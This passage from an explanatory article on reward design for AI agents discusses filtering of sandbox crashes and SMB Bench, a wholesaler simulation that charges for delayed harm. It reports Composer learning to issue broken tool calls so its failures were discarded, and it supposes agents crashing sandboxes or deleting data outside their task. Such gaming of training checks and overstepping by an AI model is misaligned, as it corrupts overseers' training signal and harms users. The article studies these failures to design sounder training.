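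Training updates a single model rather than choosing between two finished policies, but the effect is similar. Suppose the model works in A's style in 100 episodes and in B's style in another 100. Removing the broken episodes leaves 170, with an average reward of 0.64. A's episodes average 0.04 below this and B's surviving episodes 0.06 above it, so the update makes B's style more likely. If the broken episodes are instead kept and scored 0, the overall average is 0.545 and the update favours A's style.

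A fault detector that is right some of the time may be enough to prevent this. If it wrongly attributes a share m of B's crashes to the server and scores the others 0, B's average reward is

0.49 / (1 − 0.3m)

B overtakes A when m exceeds about 61%. The threshold is lower when the two policies' true success rates are closer. If B solved 80% of its surviving episodes, its true rate would be 56%, and B would overtake A once the detector missed about 22% of B's crashes.

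Counting crashes doesn't account for damage that leaves the patch intact. Suppose policy C deletes something valuable outside the repository in 30% of its episodes but solves 70% of its tasks. If only the patch is graded, C scores 0.70 under all three rules in the table. The score will reflect the deletions only if the grader also tests the sandbox itself or applies a penalty for later harm.

Even for crashes, the 49% figure reflects only the lost attempts. If breaking a machine does as much harm as solving ten tasks does good, B's average value is 0.49 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.51. A penalty of −0.2 is far too small to represent that harm.

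Counting the removed episodes would put bounds on the true success rate. If the program removes a share f of all episodes and the rest succeed at rate S, the true rate lies between (1 − f)S, if every removed episode would have failed, and (1 − f)S + f, if every one would have succeeded. With S = 70% and f = 2%, the range is 68.6% to 70.6%. With f = 16%, it is 58.8% to 74.8%. If f rises during training, the agent may be causing more of the faults. Detecting a rise requires recording f at every step.

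### A model that learned to use the filter

The papers on sandbox training describe the removal rules, and the KwaiKAT report also says how common the faults were. Pu and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias. The claim that agents become careless as a result is inferred from the arithmetic, and the retraining test that could have measured part of the effect wasn't run.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives direct evidence that a model can learn to exploit a filter on its training data. Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, learns from the responses of real users. At first, its training program discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, which is a structured request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples were then discarded and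 it never received a negative reward for them.

A model could learn to make the broken call even though discarded examples have no direct effect on it, probably because its other failures still count. When an attempt on a hard task fails, training lowers the probability of the actions the model took, and other actions become more likely because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The broken call can gain probability this way because it is the only kind of failure that training doesn't make less likely.

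The same process could work with a sandbox. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks and can often tell when an attempt is failing. If it crashes the sandbox in half of its failing episodes, and the program removes those episodes, it scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, without solving any more tasks. The agent would have to cause a crash that the software attributes to the server. Agents in Amazon's service run their commands with full administrator rights inside the container, so they can cause many kinds of crash, but one that the software misattributes to the server may be much harder to produce than an invalid tool call.

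The Composer result also raises the question of whether a model could learn to exploit the format filter in *AgentCPM-Explore*, which protects badly formatted failures from penalty in the same way. Removing that filter made the small model worse, but a designer who keeps one should track how often the model triggers it, especially on hard tasks.

Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples, which was easy to justify because the model had written every one of them. For sandbox crashes, the same fix would bring back the unfair penalty on careful agents that need more commands. A narrower rule would remove only faults that occur before the agent's first command and later faults where the server has independent evidence of another cause, such as another episode using up the memory. For the remaining crashes, the program could replay the agent's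 commands in a fresh sandbox and score the episode 0 if the crash happens again. The KwaiKAT Team found that sandbox faults were often hard to reproduce, and an agent's own mistakes may also depend on timing, so replaying the commands wouldn't settle every case.

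## A business simulation that charges for harm after its last day

Once training software deletes a coding agent's sandbox, damage left inside no longer affects the score. A designer who can foresee later harm could instead assign a value to the state the agent leaves behind and include it in the final score. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) does this in SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler that a language model runs for 90 days.

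### Short deliveries and shrinking orders

The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurant and catering customers. Each morning the agent starts a new conversation, carrying over only its own notes from earlier days. It searches the sales records, compares suppliers' offers and places orders. The rest of the day is then simulated by fixed rules.

If there isn't enough stock for a customer's order, the wholesaler can deliver less than promised or buy the missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The agent chooses in advance by turning "shortfall cover" on or off. Compensation for a short delivery is only 5% of the value of the missing goods, but in 12 of the 18 tasks, customers respond by ordering less in later weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the wholesaler loses two thirds of a customer's orders. In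 six of these 12 tasks, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. In the remaining six of the 18 tasks, customers don't react. The agent can't tell on the first morning which kind of quarter it is in.

If deliveries fall short near the end of the quarter, much of the lost business falls after day 90.

### A price for the final state

The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter:

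profit = revenue − cost of goods sold − waste − compensation − operating costs − lost-customer reserve

Unsold stock normally keeps the value the agent paid for it. However, the waste term includes closing stock that expected demand can't use up before it spoils, so an agent can't hide a bad purchase by leaving it in the warehouse. The reserve covers customers who have cut their orders because of earlier short deliveries. It deducts 30% of the price of the missing orders for 28 days after the close. If a customer orders L dollars less per day, the deduction is

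0.30 × 28 × L = 8.4L

Together, the write-down and the reserve act as a value for the final state. They serve the same purpose as V(s′) when a learner bootstraps at a time limit, except that the designer, not a trained critic, supplies the number. This avoids the overestimate in the wrecked-machine example, but experience can't correct the designer's number either.

Suppose the agent turns off cover for a restaurant on day 85. This saves $300 over the last five days, after compensation and lost sales. From day 90, the restaurant orders $100 less per day, and the wholesaler would have kept 30% of that as profit.

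| What the calculation includes | Gain from turning cover off |
|---|---|
| Results to the close, without the reserve | $300 |
| Results to the close, with the reserve | 300 − 840 = −$540 |
| The following 28 days | 300 − 840 = −$540 |
| The following year, if the orders never return | 300 − 10,950 = −$10,650 |

The reserve reverses the decision here. But if turning off cover saved $1,000, it would still score $160 with the reserve, even though a permanent loss of the orders would cost far more.

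The reserve also only partly corrects the problem that harm costs less when it starts near a deadline. Without the reserve, a loss of $1 of profit per day costs $90 if it starts on day 0 and $5 if it starts on day 85. The reserve raises these costs to $118 and $33.

### Simulations that ignore lost customers

Some other business simulations score an agent only on how much money it has at the end. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has the agent run a vending machine for a year, and *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has it run a simulated software company for 500 days. In GPT-5.6 Sol's best run on *CEO-BENCH*, the company had no customers left by day 420 but finished with $11.3 million. Claude Fable 5's company still had customers in the final week and finished with $12.6 million. A buyer would presumably pay far more for the second company, but its score is only 12% higher. The run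 doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol gave up its customers because of the deadline, but keeping them beyond day 500 would not have raised its score.

Other simulations assign a value to stock. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) counts warehouse stock at its salvage value and goods in transit at zero. *Business Arena* (2026) counts stock at 85% and money owed by customers at 97%. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) includes the liquidation value of stock, even for paid orders that have not yet arrived. None of these formulas deducts anything for customers the company has driven away.

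### Writing down the problem and acting on it

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each task and obtained 859 valid scores. They compared the models with a fixed buying rule that orders from the cheapest supplier according to recent sales and never changes its method. Only three models earned more than the rule on average:

| Buyer | All tasks | Customers don't react | Customers react |
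|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |

Nearly all of Claude Fable 5.2's lead comes from quarters in which short deliveries do no lasting harm. The other two models lead because they did better when customers reacted. A program that is based on wholesalers' practices and covers every customer from the first day earned $10,795, more than any model.

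The agents' notes suggest that even when agents understood the harm, they usually didn't act on it quickly. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters with reacting customers, run by nine of the models. In 69 of them, the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. It extended cover to all six customers within three days in only 12 of those 69. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters and never acted on it that quickly.

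These counts leave out agents that turned on cover at the start, which had less to discover. A fairer test compares how much each model extended its cover between day 14 and day 88 with and without customer reactions. No model showed a clear difference, although Gemini 4 Argon had full cover by day 14 and couldn't extend it.

The same gap appeared in ordinary stocking decisions. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent wrote down a forecast of demand, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. The researchers also replayed 50 cases in which two of the models had noted that they needed more stock, this time placing the orders. Profit for the quarter rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales.

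The models' instructions included the valuation rules, but the experimenters didn't train the models on the resulting scores. The results therefore show how well the models planned under a rule that charges for later harm, not what an agent would learn from it.

### Training from archived mornings

For the training study, Bansal and colleagues used the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Their program takes an archived quarter run by a stronger model and picks a morning between day 60 and day 85. It replays the earlier days exactly, then lets Qwen finish the quarter four times. All four attempts share the archived run's history and future chance events, so any difference in final profit comes from Qwen's decisions from that morning on.

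An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it completes the quarter with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise. The program calculates advantages as in GRPO, except that it divides by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, it gets an advantage of +3 and the others get −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the group has no effect on training. The study used 64 attempts in 16 groups, and half of the groups had mixed results.

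When attempts start late in the quarter, the closing values strongly influence which ones succeed. In one group that started on day 80, an attempt ordered 3,458 kilograms of produce in the last five days and wrote off $808 of unsold stock. It finished with $6,276, just below the archived run's $6,576, and would have counted as a success without the write-off. In another group, the only successful attempt switched on cover for every customer on day 82, which made its reserve $226 to $398 smaller than those of the other three. It beat the archived run by $260, so the reserve may have decided the result.

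The researchers also tried using dollar profits as the reward, scoring a crashed attempt at about −$65,000. An attempt's advantage is its profit minus the average of the other three. If three attempts each lose $20,000 and the fourth crashes, the three survivors each get an advantage of $15,000, even if the archived run did much better. The crash penalty therefore rewarded poor attempts just for finishing. Over four updates from the same starting states, the completion rate fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% for the yes-or-no reward. The two methods also scale their advantages differently, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

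### Fewer heavy losses, uncertain profit

The final test used a business held out of training. The trained and untrained models each ran it for 12 quarters under the same instructions, which already recommended covering every customer from the first day.

| Result | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
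| Times the agent reversed its cover, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |

The average gain is $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true gain could be zero. The drop in heavy losses amounts to only two quarters, which could easily be chance. The trained model kept its cover in place, which is stronger evidence that its behaviour changed.

In the individual results, the average gain was $1,191 in quarters where customers didn't react, slightly more than the $1,064 in quarters where customers reacted and suppliers stayed reliable. At least some of the improvement therefore did not come from preventing lasting harm to customers.

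The untrained model's worst quarter shows how much the reserve can affect the reported results. After one customer placed a normal order despite a short delivery, the agent wrongly concluded that it didn't need cover. It turned cover off 31 times in two days, and the quarter ended with a loss of $13,913, including a reserve of $4,177. Without the reserve, the loss would have been $9,736, too small to count as heavy.

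On the business used to develop the method, the comparison between the trained and untrained models depended on how the researchers scored a failed episode. One of the untrained model's runs broke down on day 75, and they scored it −$25,000. This put the trained model ahead by $1,203 on average, but it would have fallen behind if they had scored the failure above about −$10,600. Among completed quarters alone, the untrained model led by $859, well within the margin of error.

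The trained model also spent more to protect customers. On the test business, its emergency local purchases averaged $11,868 per quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. In five of its 12 quarters, the trained model ran short of money for these purchases, and customers lost their protection anyway.

### Harm that the designer has to foresee

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the reserve, because every run used the same scoring formula. Yan, Huo and colleagues made a partial comparison by removing the value of closing stock from 216 final scores, and the ranking of agents stayed the same. But those agents had made their decisions while the stock still counted. To test the reserve, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one with the reserve and one without, and then keep both businesses running after day 90.

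A customer who starts receiving full deliveries may order more again, so the harm is costly and lasting but not always irreversible. The 28-day reserve is enough if orders recover within a month, but it covers less than a twelfth of the first year's loss if they never recover. In the worst quarter above, the $4,177 reserve implies about $500 a day in missing orders. At the same 30% margin, a year of missing orders would cost about $54,000.

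The published formula also does not charge for leaving too little stock. The trained model's notes include a plan to buy nothing on day 89 because the goods would arrive after the close. That is sensible if the business ends there, but a wholesaler that opens the next morning might again have to deliver less than its customers ordered.

Bansal and colleagues could put a value on lost orders because they had written the customers' reactions into the simulator. The designer of a real business agent would also have to anticipate damage to suppliers, staff and reputation. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues warned in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that adding penalties by hand misses side effects nobody foresaw. They instead valued the final state by how quickly the agent could go on to reach a range of other goals without a reset. Breaking a vase lowers this value because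 no later task can use the vase.

The simplest form of the method gave the agent a reason to interfere with other people, for example by taking someone's food so that the food would still be available for a later task. Krakovna and colleagues corrected this by ignoring goals that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing. They tested the method only in small grid worlds.

SMB Bench could use a more direct method, because its simulator can already continue from any saved morning. After day 90, the fixed buying rule could run the business for another year, and the profit from that year could replace the reserve. This would count slow recoveries, permanent losses and empty shelves without a separate price for each, but it would still miss any harm that the simulator doesn't model.
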